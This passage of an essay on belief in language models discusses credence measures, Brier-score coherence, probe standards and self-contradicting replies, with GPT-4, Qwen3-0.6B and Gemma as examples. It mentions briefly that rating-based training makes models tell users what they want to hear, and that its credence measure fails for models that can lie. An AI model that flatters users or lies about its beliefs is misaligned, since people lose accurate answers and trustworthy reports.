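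For GPT-4, this gives a description such as "it rejects 13 as a factor of 9677 when asked directly, but offers 13 as a factor after saying that 9677 isn't prime". The description is accurate and lets a user predict both kinds of reply, but it doesn't explain why they differ, so it is compatible with several of the five accounts.

The comparison with people is also limited because a chat model's answer and its verdict are both words. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes intellectualism as the view that people whose words and behaviour conflict believe what they say. Schwitzgebel, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues instead that belief depends on how a person acts and reacts overall. Neither view directly settles whether to trust the model's answer or its verdict. An intellectualist could favour the verdict if it comes from more careful reasoning,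 but a one-token "No" needn't involve more reasoning than the answer it rejects.

### Standards for belief in a language model

To ask whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, we need a standard for when it has them. Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you are not a head chef, believing that you are is a mistake, but imagining it is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to predict text, even if some of them represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs and are arational, like a toaster. A model further trained to be truthful may have beliefs, and can then be irrational.

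They also define how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*, using the replies to "Is it the case that *p*?"

credence in *p* = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose a model is asked whether 84 candles are left, and it gives replies such as "yes" a total probability of 0.15, replies such as "no" 0.45, and evasive replies 0.40. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence that 84 candles are left is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25. If the same method gives a credence of 0.45 that 84 candles are not left, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to 0.70 instead of 1.

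Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why incoherent credences matter. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 0.7, raising each by 0.15 makes them coherent and improves the score whether or not the claim is true.

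| Credences (84 left, 84 not left) | Score if 84 are left | Score if 84 are not left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.45 | 0.765 | 0.365 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.320 |

A model that aims at truth has a reason to keep its credences coherent, but Qwen3-0.6B's were not. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, which reversed every right answer, the model still mostly answered YES.

This measure of credence is a validator score, because it uses only replies to a question about *p* and not the generator's answer. A model could therefore have perfectly coherent credences and still keep writing answers that it gives a low credence. Hofweber and colleagues limit their measure to beliefs revealed in replies to questions and acknowledge that it fails for models that can lie. Because the measure assumes that the validator expresses the model's belief, it can't settle whether the validator or the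 generator does.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief in the model's internal representations instead. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees.

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects.
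- **Use.** The model relies on it to decide what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, so models may not represent truth uniformly.

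The standard of use bears most directly on the disconnection argument. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. An experimenter shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation to choose its advice. Marks and Tegmark also changed activations, but they measured the effect on replies of "True" or "False". Such a test shows that a representation guides a verdict, but does not show whether it also guides the answers a model writes unprompted. The same limit applies to the intervention by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

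The two approaches disagree about why a text predictor might lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system can track truth as a means to another goal, as humans do even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a predictor may represent the world accurately, but deny that this is enough for belief. The dispute matters less for chat models, since both approaches allow that these models might have beliefs. But training on human ratings may not give a model truth as its aim. Hofweber and colleagues concede that such ratings reward what people believe to be true, and Herrmann and Levinstein say the resulting models get better at telling users what they want to hear.

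Hofweber and colleagues point out that text from the internet is full of contradictions, so a model may also contradict itself because it has learned that text faithfully. This could be what happened when Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre replaced the invented cures with new ones and the models went on accepting both. To separate a failure of coherence from faithful learning, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text is. Hofweber's team did this in a companion study with partly artificial data, and reports that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

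### Can a model believe what it contradicts?

The argument for saying that such a model has a belief is that doing so helps us predict its behavior. If GPT-4 believes that 13 isn't a factor of 9677, we should expect it to reject the opposite claim however it is worded, to get the division right, and to stop listing 13 as a factor when it can reason first. Inconsistency alone doesn't rule out belief, because people are also inconsistent, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. On this view, when the model lists 13 as a factor, it fails to use a belief it has.

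One objection is that a model's verdict is no better a guide to what it believes than its written answer. A verdict can change with the wording or the cut-off, and a written answer can change with the sampling. If we choose the verdict because it is right, we are using our own knowledge to decide what the model knows. The verdict can also be wrong, as when GPT-3.5 gave a correct answer about yogurt and then reported a mistake in it.

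The evidence that a model holds a belief is stronger in some of these examples than in others. It is reasonable to say that GPT-4 has a belief about its factors, because the direct question isolates one simple division and step-by-step reasoning removed most of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the verdicts changed under different wordings, so this remains a hypothesis about the model's other replies. Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES is not evidence of any belief, and its margins show only that it can partly rank conclusions. For most of Gemma's flagged quiz answers, we can say at most that it doubted the answer it gave, not that it had a belief about the right one.
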